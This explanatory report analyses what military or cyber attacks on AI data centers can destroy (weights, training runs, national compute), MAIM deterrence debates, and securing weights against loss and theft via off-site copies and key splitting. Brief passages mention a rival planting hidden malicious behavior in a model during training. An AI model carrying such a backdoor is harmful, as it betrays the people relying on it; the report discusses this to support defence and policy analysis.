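# What Has to Survive an Attack on AI Compute: Model Weights, Training Runs or National Capacity

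## Three things an attack can destroy

Companies train and run AI models in data centers, which are buildings or campuses that hold tens of thousands of specialized chips and the equipment that powers and cools them. These sites became military targets in 2026, with attacks in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine. *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) describes the attacks as a new front in war. The severity of such an attack depends on what the defender needed to keep. One building can house a finished model, a model still in training and a large share of a country's AI chips, and losing the building affects each differently.

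Suppose a developer sells access to one model and is sixty days into a ninety-day effort to train the next. Both jobs run at its largest data center, which holds 5 percent of the country's AI chips, and an attack destroys the data center. The old model survives if anyone kept a copy of its files somewhere else. The new one could lose a few hours of progress or all sixty days, depending on where the developer saved it. The country still has 95 percent of its chips, which may or may not be enough to meet existing demand.

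The case is invented, but sites of this importance exist. The top campus in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, has about 1,037 megawatts for computing hardware alone, more than the roughly 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego draws on average. Epoch AI also cautions that a whole data center is not necessarily devoted to one training run, so a single strike can easily interrupt several kinds of work.

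### Weights, runs and capacity

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training. They are stored in files, and running the model requires those files, software and suitable chips. These chips, called *accelerators*, are built for the arithmetic of AI and include graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, distinguishes GPUs from ordinary processors by their ability to do many calculations at once.

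A *training run* is the computation that produces one model. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) describes it as weeks to months of work on tens of thousands of accelerators, ending with one fixed file of weights. *Inference* is running the finished model to get answers or actions from it. Separate queries can go to separate machines, but the accelerators in a training run constantly exchange results, so a fault in a few can stop the rest.

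Resuming an interrupted training run requires more than the weights. The optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, keeps running averages for each one, and *DataStates-LLM* (2026) states that a successful restart needs these too. The *training state* is everything required to continue: weights, optimizer values, position in the data and settings. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the training state at one moment.

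Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, itemize a checkpoint for a model with 166.7 billion parameters (learned numbers, nearly all of them weights). The weights take up 621 GiB (a GiB is slightly more than a billion bytes), and so does each of two sets of optimizer averages. Step counters, the position in the data, the state of the random number generator and the configuration add only about 0.04 GiB. The total is 1,863 GiB, or 12 bytes per parameter. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TierCheck*, count 14 bytes because they also save a two-byte working copy of each weight, which Tao and colleagues rebuild after loading. Inference needs only the working copy, which for Tao and colleagues' model is about 310 GiB, a sixth of the checkpoint's size. Either file would fit on one large hard drive, so storage space is no reason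 to keep the only copy on site.

*National capacity* is all the accelerators a country can power and use, for training and inference together. Chips in a warehouse with no electricity do not count. Even a very large site is usually a modest part of the total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put 13 large American data centers at about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million "H100-equivalents" delivered worldwide (the H100 is an Nvidia GPU used here as a unit of measure), or a little over 1 percent each on average. In a country with only two or three sites, each one holds a much larger share of national capacity.

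Counting chips also leaves out how efficiently people use them. *Effective compute* is physical computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, so a method that halves the computation needed for training doubles the effective compute of the same hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites projections that training methods will use computing power two to six times more efficiently each year. Those gains are held in code and in what people know, so they can survive a strike on a data center.

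### How to measure each loss

For weights, the measure is the chance that at least one intact, usable copy remains. If each of *n* copies has the same chance *p* of being lost, independently of the others, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − *pⁿ*. With three copies and a 10 percent risk to each, that is 99.9 percent. If there is also a 2 percent chance of an event in which all three are lost together, the figure drops to just under 98 percent, and more copies exposed to the same event will hardly raise it. To check that backups are usable, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* advises regular tests of backup tapes to confirm that the files can be restored without errors.

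Two numbers describe the damage to a training run, and NIST defines a target, set in advance, for each. The "recovery point objective" is the point before an outage to which an organization can restore its data, given the latest backup. The "recovery time objective" is the longest a system can stay down before the effects become unacceptable. This report drops "objective" when it means the quantities themselves. The *recovery point* is how much work or data is lost, measured back to the last usable copy, and the *recovery time* is how long it takes until the lost function works again.

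NIST adds that the time needed to reprocess lost data counts towards the recovery time. For a training run that is a serious matter, since the replacement chips may be fewer and slower. What the developer cares about is the delay to completion:

delay = *W* + (*R* + *L*) / *s* − *R*

Here *W* is the wait before training restarts, *R* the training time that remained before the attack, *L* the lost work (the recovery point) and *s* the speed of the new setup relative to the old. In the imagined case, *R* is 30 days. Suppose the developer needs 20 days to find other chips and gets half as many, so that *s* is roughly 0.5. With an off-site checkpoint six hours old, the new model arrives about 50 days late, and only half a day of that comes from the lost work. With a checkpoint ten days old, the delay is 70 days. If the attack destroyed every checkpoint, it is 170 days. Frequent off-site saves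 can therefore shorten the delay a great deal, but once little work is lost, nearly all of the remaining delay comes from the shortage of chips.

For national capacity, the measures are the share that survives and the time it takes to recover. Recovery can mean regaining the old total or reaching the level the country would have had without the attack. A country that was already adding chips will reach the first well before the second. The two dates could be far apart in a period when, according to Epoch AI's tracking, the record for the largest single data center has doubled every seven months.

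### Hardening, dispersal and rebuild

*Hardening* means making one site harder to damage or disable, for example by putting its transformers behind reinforced walls. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists other options, including underground construction, anti-drone jamming and air defense. It warns that all of them are costly and may not protect a site from a sustained swarm of cheap drones or from damage to the power supply outside the site.

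*Dispersal* means spreading copies or computing over sites that are unlikely to be lost together. For example, a developer can keep a second copy of the weights in a distant city. Developers can also spread the computing, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes several data centers working together on training or inference. Spreading files creates more copies, whereas a government that spreads its accelerators over ten sites still has the same number and only limits how many a single strike can destroy.

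Cloud companies already sell a form of dispersal called the *availability zone*, which is one of several separate data center groups in a cloud region that are meant to back each other up. According to AWS's *Availability Zones*, each of Amazon's zones has its own power infrastructure and networking, and the zones in a region are up to 100 kilometers apart, far enough to avoid failing together and close enough to synchronize data almost instantly. Microsoft says of its own zones that a single data center does not offer this protection by itself. Amazon lists fires, floods, earthquakes, tornadoes and failures of power, water or fiber among the shared disasters it designs against, but not deliberate attacks. A tornado that hits one zone does not make the next zone more likely to be hit, but an attacker with enough drones can target all of them on the same night.

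*Rebuild* means restoring lost capacity by repairing or replacing what was damaged, or by reassigning what survives. Reassignment is usually the quickest because the chips already have power. The developer in the imagined case could switch accelerators at a second site from customers' queries to the unfinished run.

### Four kinds of harm

An attack can destroy hardware, cut off power or cooling, corrupt or delete data, or cut the supply of new chips. These affect the survival of model weights, training runs and national capacity quite differently.

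| Harm | Weights | Training run | National capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyed hardware | Gone only if every copy was on site | Stops until the developer finds other chips | **Falls until replacements arrive** |
| Lost power or cooling | Files on disk normally survive | **Stops at once; work held only in memory is gone** | Falls until the utilities return |
| Corrupted or deleted data | **Can reach every connected copy** | Goes back to the last clean checkpoint | Chips remain, though software may need reinstalling |
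| Cut-off chip supply | No effect | No effect unless the run needs new chips | **Stays where it is, and losses become permanent** |

*Bold marks the goal that each harm threatens most.*

Destroyed hardware is the most visible harm and, for capacity, the hardest to undo. Nobody can restore an accelerator from a backup.

Cutting power or cooling is an easier way to stop a site. Brookings notes that disabling transformers, generators or cooling systems can take a large cluster offline, and Vogt and Kollars, writing for the Modern War Institute, add that sites also depend on local water and data lines. If the chips are undamaged, the site can run again once power is restored, but a wider grid outage would affect national capacity too. A training run can also lose recent progress, depending on where developers save it. Han and colleagues keep the most frequent saves in the memory of the same machine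 and of a neighbor in the same rack, and send full copies to remote storage less often. This suits ordinary conditions. Of the 466 interruptions in 54 days of Meta's Llama 3 run, which they cite, 419 were unexpected failures of single GPUs or machines. But when a whole rack loses power or cooling, only the remote copy survives. Han and colleagues treat that event as rare and accept the slower recovery. An attack on a site's power supply would do this to every rack at once, so the loss to plan for is all progress since the last remote copy.

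The greatest threat to weights is data corruption or deletion, because storing copies far apart does not protect against it. If two sites synchronize their files, a deletion or bad write at one is copied to the other, and the fast copying that helps protect against fire also spreads the damage quickly. The usual defense is to keep a copy that is offline or that nobody can overwrite. Theft is a separate problem because it leaves the owner's copy in place. Older checkpoints give a training run some protection, provided that the developer kept them and notices the damage before deleting the clean ones to save space.

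A cut in chip supply destroys nothing immediately, but it takes away the ability to replace lost chips. The supply chain has very few alternatives at some points. According to USCC, the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC, the largest contract manufacturer, makes chips for companies including Nvidia and AMD. Supply can also be cut without an attack on a factory. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, Connor Martin expects that Russia will be unable to easily replace the American-designed Nvidia A100s in its damaged data centers.

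### When the goals come apart

A developer can succeed at one goal and fail at another. For example, the working weights of the 166.7-billion-parameter model would survive on a drive in a safe, but running them takes at least four accelerators with 80 GiB of memory each, the type Han and colleagues used in their tests. Serving a large public takes vastly more. If the developer lost all its chips, it would still have the model but could not run it.

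Conversely, an attack could leave capacity nearly intact, with 95 percent of the country's accelerators still working, but erase sixty days of training by destroying the building that held the only checkpoints. More chips would make it faster to repeat the training, but they could not recover the lost training state.

Even with good checkpoints, the goals can compete for the surviving accelerators. Any that the developer moves to the unfinished training run can no longer serve the old model's customers, so the developer may well let the new model wait. The government might not see that delay as an emergency, as long as other companies' models are still running on surviving accelerators.

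## What deterrence arguments assume an attack would destroy

Much of the writing about attacks on AI development comes from people who study deterrence. In their scenarios, a state tries to stop a rival that it fears is about to build *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task. Whether an attack could succeed depends on what it would have to destroy.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

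In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They predicted that great powers would sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence before it succeeded, since the rival might come to dominate everyone else or lose control of its own system. Because such sabotage could reach every major project, they expected a standoff, which they named *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM) after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

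Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, their reply to critics, points to projections that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to disrupt it. They want only to delay destabilizing projects for some years, until states have agreements they can verify. An attack can therefore succeed by causing enough delay, even if everything it destroys can eventually be replaced.

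According to *Refining MAIM* (2025), sabotage would start covertly, then escalate to overt cyberattacks, physical attacks and finally broader hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Espionage would come first, because a state has to know what its rival is building. The essay is by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors a global halt to frontier AI development. Hendrycks and Khoja add that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI chips.

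| Step | Goal it attacks | What the victim normally keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage, including theft of weights | None of the three | Everything except its exclusive hold on the model |
| Covert sabotage of training | Training run | Earlier checkpoints and all its chips |
| Overt cyberattack | Training run, and national capacity if equipment fails | Off-site copies and undamaged chips |
| Physical attack on data centers | Training run and part of national capacity | Off-site copies and chips elsewhere |
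| Blocked chip supply | Growth and repair of national capacity | Weights, current runs and installed chips |
| Broader hostilities | None directly | Its AI projects, at a much higher price |

None of these steps is meant to erase a finished model. In the argument, weights are mainly something to steal. A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* counts theft as a kind of maiming attack, since it narrows the gap between the two states. Backups would not restore the victim's lead.

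Hendrycks and Khoja expect protection against all this to cost too much. Frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily. They also describe security at most AI companies as lax and the chip supply chain as fragile. They argue that fixing these weaknesses soon would take so much time and effort that the project would fall behind its competitors.

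The argument that protection costs too much is strong for capacity but weak for files. Checkpoints are small enough to copy off site, so a developer can protect a run's saved progress from destruction for very little money, even though keeping spies away from the weights is expensive. Burying a gigawatt of chips is also expensive, so an attacker who relies on the high cost of protection has to target the chips and the buildings.

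### Whether sabotage can hold a project back

Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with seven features that they think make nuclear deterrence work. One is that a nuclear counterattack is very likely to devastate its target, whereas a maiming attack may not. Cyberattacks might not stop AI development completely, and a developer can rebuild a wrecked data center or move training to another facility. They add that distributed training could make a project less dependent on particular sites, and that a determined military program might build underground.

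Moving a training run is much faster than rebuilding a datacenter, but it requires a recent checkpoint and enough free accelerators. In the imagined case, the new model was about 50 days late even with a fresh off-site checkpoint, and a shortage of chips caused nearly all of the delay. Rebuilding takes new chips as well as a new building, and Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of chips for months or years. The objection is therefore strongest where a country has spare accelerators. If an attacker could destroy or tie those up too, the developer would have to wait for factories to make more.

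Hendrycks and Khoja also reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. They argue that a state that insists on racing would have to spend heavily on hardening, leaving less for research, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable defense of MAIM as a way to bargain, but it leaves open whether an attack would stop a project whose government refused to bargain.

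MIRI's essay sets out seven conditions for deterrence. Most concern red lines, resolve and how leaders weigh risks, but two depend on what an attack can destroy. The attacker must be able to carry out its threat, and the damage must outweigh what the rival hopes to gain. Abecassis doubts that either condition would be met, because developers track a model's performance closely during training. They would probably notice tampering before the run ended, and could then return to the last good saved version. The Stuxnet worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, but Abecassis estimates that it affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. AI chips vary in design and belong to different organizations, and an operator who spots an attack can cut the power before it spreads. It would also be hard to hit enough of the hardware with missiles and drones.

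Abecassis cites two tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a crisis. The American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both continued at a slower pace. He had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development. He calls the sample limited, and the outcomes of such games depend on what the organizers and players already believe about sabotage, so they are better evidence of how informed people expect a conflict to go than of how much damage a data center would suffer.

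MIRI argues that sabotage, if it can only cause delay, is too weak a threat to deter a state that thinks world dominance is at stake. It suggests drawing the red line earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. That line would be easier to monitor, and deterrence would then focus on national capacity instead of the training run.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, state the requirement in terms of time. Their *breakout time* is how long a country would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI. For threats of sabotage to keep a rival back,

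time to detect + time to disrupt < breakout time

Large training runs are good targets for an attacker because they need many thousands of chips and are relatively easy to notice. But a country may already have a model that needs only a little more training to become dangerous, and Barnett and Scher think other states could find that training very difficult to anticipate or prevent. The existing weights would then matter most, and they can survive the loss of almost every large data center.

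Barnett and Scher also ask whether a state can keep repeating its sabotage. Attackers use up their methods and defenders close the gaps, so attackers might eventually run out of methods that work. In the imagined case, where each attack causes 50 days of delay, a six-month delay takes four successful attacks. If each attack has an 80 percent chance of success (another invented number), all four would succeed only 41 percent of the time, and the odds should worsen as the defender learns.

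Physical damage, however, accumulates. A developer can restore its files after tampering without losing any chips, but each data center it loses leaves fewer places to move its work after the next attack. Later strikes could therefore cause longer delays than the first, at least until new chips arrive. Spare accelerators become more valuable to the defender with each attack, while each additional copy of the checkpoint adds less.

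### The argument for staying vulnerable

Supporters of MAIM have a reason to oppose hardening and dispersal if these would defeat the threat. The reader who replied under Wildeford and Delaney's article accepts that a state could escape by hardening and dispersing its compute, hiding its progress or threatening all-out retaliation, but argues that states should try to preserve mutual vulnerability even as technology changes. States that value this stability might agree to keep their compute centralized, disclose how much they have and where it is, and not harden it in certain ways. A state could also enforce part of this alone by threatening to attack a project that tries to build a large underground data center.

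Barnett and Scher cite a Cold War precedent, the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defenses that might have undermined nuclear deterrence, and raise the possibility of a ban on data centers in bunkers or on submarines. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, lists further measures for people who prefer MAIM to an American race to build artificial superintelligence (ASI). The United States could build data centers in remote places, away from critical military and civilian infrastructure, so that sabotage would kill fewer people. It could also forgo the highest level of cybersecurity.

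*Superintelligence Strategy* treats physical attack as a last resort, after quieter methods. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend solely on the threat of missile strikes and become dangerously unstable. On this view, a government that protected its networks perfectly but left its buildings exposed might make a strike on those buildings more likely.

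It is hard to leave AI projects open to sabotage by rival governments without exposing them to other attackers. Barnett and Scher note that security would have to be strong enough to stop models from spreading to non-state groups, yet weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage each other's projects. That balance is hard to strike for networks and nearly impossible for buildings, since a roof left thin so that a treaty partner could strike through it is just as thin against anyone else with drones. The 2026 attacks on data centers happened during ordinary wars, and no agreement between Washington and Beijing about superintelligence would have covered them. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat heavy hardening, combined with a refusal to negotiate, as a sign of belligerence, but an operator in the Gulf now has reason to want thicker walls simply to survive attacks like these.

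Leaving a large campus exposed also puts at risk work that no rival objects to, such as answering customers' queries. Wildeford and Delaney mention that states could separate this work from training by agreeing on more specialized infrastructure for AI development. A country could then protect the sites that serve the public and leave only its training sites open to attack. But this would work only if the protected chips were poor at training, so the government would lose the option of reassigning them to an unfinished training run.

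Delaney gives the opposite advice to those who would rather see the United States race: harden data centers in advance, invest in distributed training and commit to severe retaliation. So the choice between exposure and protection depends partly on whether a MAIM standoff would arise at all. Delaney breaks that question into three premises, with the United States in the lead and China as the attacker:

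- China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 percent).
- China then carries out attacks that delay American development by at least six months (about 60 percent).
- The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60 percent).

The second and third figures are conditional on the earlier premises, so multiplying the figures gives about a 25 percent chance that all the premises hold. These are one researcher's estimates, and they concern a slowdown of six months or more, which is much easier to achieve than stopping a country's AI development.

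The last two premises depend most on what an attack can destroy. The United States might keep racing if it could train in hardened underground sites or across many locations. But Delaney points out that compute is very centralized, and that building these defenses would take money and time, during which China might catch up.

The review also includes two possibilities other than a wrecked data center. China could plant hidden malicious behavior in an American model, or merely claim to have done so. Every copy of the weights would survive, but the American government might no longer trust them for military use. The other possibility is nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which could damage power grids and electronics across the continent and set AI development back by years. They would harm national capacity as a whole, along with much of civilian life, and Delaney considers such an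 attack far less likely than a cyberattack.

### Restraint and resilience

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay, Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium" in which states protect their AI industries and the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would also gather better intelligence on AI programs abroad and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. To make a preemptive strike unrewarding, it would conceal, disperse, defend and harden parts of its AI infrastructure, and add redundancy.

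The proposal rests on a different view of how superintelligence will arrive. Mazarr expects many small steps, at different times in different fields, with no single moment that gives one country lasting dominance. If so, no single training run is worth a war, and a country should instead protect its ability to keep developing and using AI. Mazarr also thinks that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Cold War peace depended on each side knowing that the other could still retaliate after a first strike, while MAIM depends on AI projects being unable to survive one. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM is a form of preemption, so critics should not judge it by the standards of retaliation.

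Mazarr's most important claim for the defender is that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The reader defending MAIM describes a situation with "few frontier datacenters". Both may be right, because they are counting different things. A handful of sites could hold the leading projects, while a country's whole AI sector includes many more data centers and the power and chip supplies that support them.

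*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), a later RAND paper, takes a similar position. It puts the resilience of the AI ecosystem ahead of winning the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most tasks. Mueller and Mazarr had already criticized MAIM together, with Rehman, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), so this is not independent support.

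Rehman and colleagues argued that a state which halts its program to avoid an attack loses essentially as much as one whose program is attacked, because both lose the program. That is true if only the program matters. But a state that halts can use its accelerators for other work, while a state that is physically attacked may lose the accelerators too. The threat of physical attack is therefore a stronger deterrent to a government that cares about its total computing capacity than to one that cares only about the race.

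A defender can also try to deter attacks without changing the buildings. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit in advance to specific responses, such as economic sanctions, if another state steals model weights or attacks AI infrastructure. Such a commitment might prevent an attack, but it would not help a developer resume training after one.

### Stopping a run, a project and a country

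An attack can stop a training run without stopping the project behind it, and can stop a project without stopping the rest of the country's AI development. Evidence that an attack can stop a training run therefore does not show that it can stop a country's AI development.

Stopping a training run is the easy part, at least when the run occupies a single site, as in the imagined case. Even MIRI's skeptical essay accepts that sabotage can set a developer back.

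The developer would still have staff, code, copies of the weights and access to other chips, so to stop the project the attacker would have to hit each site where training could resume, or attack again whenever it did. How much delay is enough depends on how far behind the attacker is. Wildeford and Delaney estimate that China was about six months behind the United States from 2022 to 2025. A state that far behind would need roughly six months of delay to catch up, provided that nobody disrupted its own work in return. The 50-day delay in the imagined case would be too short for it, but might be enough for a state only a few weeks behind.

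Stopping a country from finishing the model is far harder. Suppose its government will give every surviving accelerator to the unfinished model. If the run needs a share *r* of the original national capacity, the attacker must destroy more than 1 − *r* of it. The imagined run used at most 5 percent, so the attacker would have to destroy over 95 percent of the country's accelerators to prevent another run of the same size and speed. If the government accepted a slower run, the attacker would have to destroy even more.

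In practice the threshold would be lower. Chips scattered over many small sites are hard to use together on one model, and few governments would shut down every other AI service to free chips for training. The threshold also falls as training runs grow relative to national capacity. If the largest run needs 40 percent of the country's accelerators, losing a little over 60 percent would leave too few to repeat it at full speed. Simulated strikes can help estimate the threshold more precisely. The effect lasts only until the country rebuilds, unless the attacker also cuts the country's chip supply.

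An attacker that wants to stay the only state with AGI faces the largest of these tasks. It would have to hold back every capable developer in the rival country, including those that had not yet begun a large training run, for as long as it wanted the monopoly to last. In *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, Burdette and Demelash consider war over AGI unlikely, but find that a preventive attack is relatively more likely to be made to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one.

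American planners have not yet decided what they would be trying to achieve. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that officials rehearse a scenario in which Washington must decide when and how to block a Chinese effort to build AGI. Their answers would differ greatly depending on whether they took the target to be China's leading training run or all of its developers. The paper also recommends preparing to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first. That approach would leave the model in existence and aim to end China's exclusive hold on it.

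Once a state has AI that can automate AI research, even destroying most of its data centers may not be enough. Barnett and Scher point out that its breakout time may be very short even with limited compute. They suggest that countries might have to delete these systems and go back to weaker ones. Other states would struggle to verify the deletion, because one hidden copy of the weights would be enough to restore the model.

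## Keeping the weights: copies, keys and theft

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second network link can copy in about 27 minutes. Because copying is so quick, a developer that loses a finished model to a strike on one site probably either forgot to make a second copy or decided against it for fear that someone else would get hold of the model.

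That worry is reasonable, because a thief needs only one copy, and it can be smaller than the original file. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) notes that versions with only 4 bits per weight still perform decently, which would shrink the trillion-parameter model to half a terabyte. The report advises developers to assume that the useful part of the weights is at least ten times smaller than the file. The size of the weights still helps the defender, however. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that nobody can memorize terabytes or pass them on in conversation, and that moving them out of a building unnoticed is hard.

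Developers do not always know how many copies they have. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, some weights are still stored on researchers' own machines and laptops. A laptop in another city might well survive an attack on the data center, but it is a poor backup and an easy target for thieves.

### Three copies, three chances of theft

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer keeps an unencrypted copy of the weights at each of three sites. During a war, each copy has a 70 percent chance of surviving and a 5 percent chance of being stolen, independently of the others. The probability that at least one copy survives is 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3 percent. The probability that at least one is stolen is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3 percent.

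A fourth site would raise the model's chance of survival by about 2 percentage points, to 99.2 percent, and the risk of theft by about 4 points, to 18.5 percent. Whether to add it depends on which outcome the developer fears more. If the model could help with weapons or large-scale hacking, most governments would probably consider theft worse than losing the last copy, because the thief would have the model permanently. On these numbers, they would stop at two or three copies.

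An encrypted copy is useless to a thief without the key, so the developer can keep as many encrypted copies as it likes. But it has to protect the key from both loss and theft, and the key is only 32 bytes long at the 256-bit strength that RAND recommends. If the only key is at one separate site with the same 70 percent chance of surviving, there is a 68 percent chance that the developer will still have a usable copy. Encryption does very little to prevent theft if the key is stored beside every copy.

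### Splitting the key

*Threshold secret sharing*, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, avoids both problems. The owner turns the key into several *shares* and gives each to a different custodian. The owner also chooses how many shares are needed to rebuild the key, and anyone holding fewer learns nothing about it.

The simplest version needs two shares and uses a straight line. Let the secret be 12. The owner picks a random slope, say 5, and draws the line *y* = 12 + 5*x*. One custodian gets the point (1, 17), another gets (2, 22), a third gets (3, 27), and so on. Any two points fix the line, and the secret is its height at *x* = 0. A single point fits a line through any height at all. If the owner wants to require three shares, the line becomes a curve,

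*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*²

where *s* is the key and the other two coefficients are random. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, which is what makes too few shares completely uninformative. Each share is about as long as the key, so a custodian could keep one on a sheet of paper in a safe.

The table applies this to the illustrative case. Each share has the same 70 percent chance of surviving and 5 percent chance of theft, and the shares are kept away from the three encrypted copies. Recovering a usable model requires a surviving copy and enough surviving shares, and a thief would likewise have to steal a copy and enough shares.

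| Arrangement | Key survives | Thief rebuilds the key | Usable model survives | Thief gets a readable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No encryption | n/a | n/a | 97.3% | 14.3% |
| Five shares, any three needed | 83.7% | 0.12% | 81.4% | 0.02% |
| Five shares, any two needed | 96.9% | 2.3% | 94.3% | 0.3% |
| Nine shares, any four needed | 97.5% | 0.06% | 94.8% | 0.01% |

With five shares, the developer still has to trade the risk of theft against the risk of loss, but less sharply than before. Requiring three shares to recover the key makes theft very unlikely but leaves a real risk of losing the key, and requiring two does the reverse. Nine shares with any four required do better than either five-share scheme on every measure. The shares are so small that adding custodians takes little extra storage, but each share still needs a safe, a trustworthy holder and regular checks that it is still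 there.

Assembling the key also adds to the recovery time. Four custodians in four cities may need days to do it when airports are closed and phones are down. A site that is already running the model has decrypted it and can keep serving users without the custodians, as long as it does not have to restart from an encrypted file.

### When losses come together

These calculations assume that sites fail independently, which they would not in a war. Suppose a limited conflict and a wide one are equally likely, and each site has a 95 percent chance of surviving the first and a 45 percent chance of surviving the second. Each site's overall chance of survival is still 70 percent, but the chance that at least one of the three copies survives falls from 97.3 to 91.7 percent, and the chance that at least four of the nine key shares survive falls from 97.5 to 81.9 percent. The drop is larger for the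 key because recovering it requires several sites to survive, which is much less likely in a wide war.

Theft can be correlated too. If the same person administers all nine safes, or the same flawed software guards them, one bribe or one bug is enough to defeat the threshold. Custodians should therefore differ in more than location, for example in employer, equipment and perhaps country. For similar reasons, the security standard discussed below requires encryption devices from two different suppliers on each link between sites.

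At least one copy should also be offline, as with any backup, and somebody should check it.

### A copy that can still run

The usual check is a *cryptographic hash*, a short fingerprint computed from the whole file. Changing a single bit produces a different fingerprint. The developer computes the hash when it saves the weights, then recomputes it at each site and compares the two. An intruder who can rewrite the file could also rewrite a hash stored next to it, so the developer has to keep the original hash elsewhere or protect it with a digital signature that the intruder cannot forge. Large files are usually hashed in pieces, which lets the developer replace only the damaged pieces from another copy.

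A matching hash proves that the file has not changed since the developer computed the hash, but not that the model was sound at the time. If an attacker had introduced hidden behavior during training, every copy would still match. In one of Delaney's scenarios, a rival claims to have tampered with a government's model. The government could use old hashes to rule out changes made after they were computed, but would have to examine the model's behavior to rule out earlier ones. Occasionally restoring a copy and running it on a fixed set of tests is worthwhile anyway, since it also shows whether the rest of the system works.

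The rest includes the model's configuration, the program that turns text into the numbers the model processes, and the serving software, which engineers often tune for one kind of chip. An archive made for one generation of accelerators might need weeks of work before it ran on another. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only two other things, the model's architecture and computing power. The owner needs both just as much.

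Some of what the owner needs is in people's heads. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes know-how as spread across code, documents, messages, experimental systems and human expertise. That makes it hard to keep secret, but also hard to destroy with one strike. Access to weights tends to be more concentrated. Some of the experts interviewed for the 2024 report insisted that weights cannot be secure unless access is limited to a few dozen people at most; others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. If a developer keeps the list that short and everyone on it works in the same building, an attack could leave intact backups that nobody has the authority or the skill to run. Deputies at another site would solve this, but would add a few potential insider threats.

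The trillion-parameter model needs relatively few accelerators. At two bytes per weight, just holding it in memory takes 25 accelerators with 80 gigabytes each. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, is the same size and *open-weight*, meaning that anyone can download it. Moonshot stores it at roughly one byte per weight, and its deployment guide lists 16 Nvidia H200s, or two standard servers, as the smallest setup for long documents. A 4-bit version would just about fit on one server with eight 80-gigabyte accelerators. A developer could therefore keep a compressed copy and one or two servers at a remote site, where they could answer urgent queries for a few people if everything else were destroyed.

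### Security built against theft

Most published work on securing weights has focused on theft. RAND's 2024 report, which drew on interviews with about thirty experts, covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, not protecting their availability. It defines five security levels. At Security Level 1, a developer can expect to stop amateurs, and at Security Level 5 (SL5), it could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

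Several of the measures make a last-minute rescue of the weights impossible. From Level 3, the developer stores weights in a few centrally managed places, and each new full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. At Level 4, hardware limits the data leaving the protected system each year to about 5 percent of the size of the weights. At that rate, weights that an ordinary link would copy in 27 minutes would take twenty years to copy out. Some experts called such limits extremely useful, while others expected them to fail against thieves and severely harm legitimate work.

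Level 5 goes further by putting security ahead of keeping the system running and allowing no way to recover the data if the key is lost. This rule is reasonable protection against a thief who impersonates an executive and claims to have forgotten the key, but it means the weights last only as long as the key does. Threshold sharing is compatible with the rule if the shares are the normal means of access, using them requires the same strict approval, and there is no separate recovery route.

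RAND also proposes storing weights in devices modeled on *hardware security modules*, sealed units that use a secret without revealing it. The unit would answer queries and allow limited fine-tuning, but could not output the weights. RAND leaves open whether such a unit should be able to pass its weights to another one. If it cannot, and a physical attack destroyed all but one unit, the defender could use that unit until it broke but could not copy its weights to a second site.

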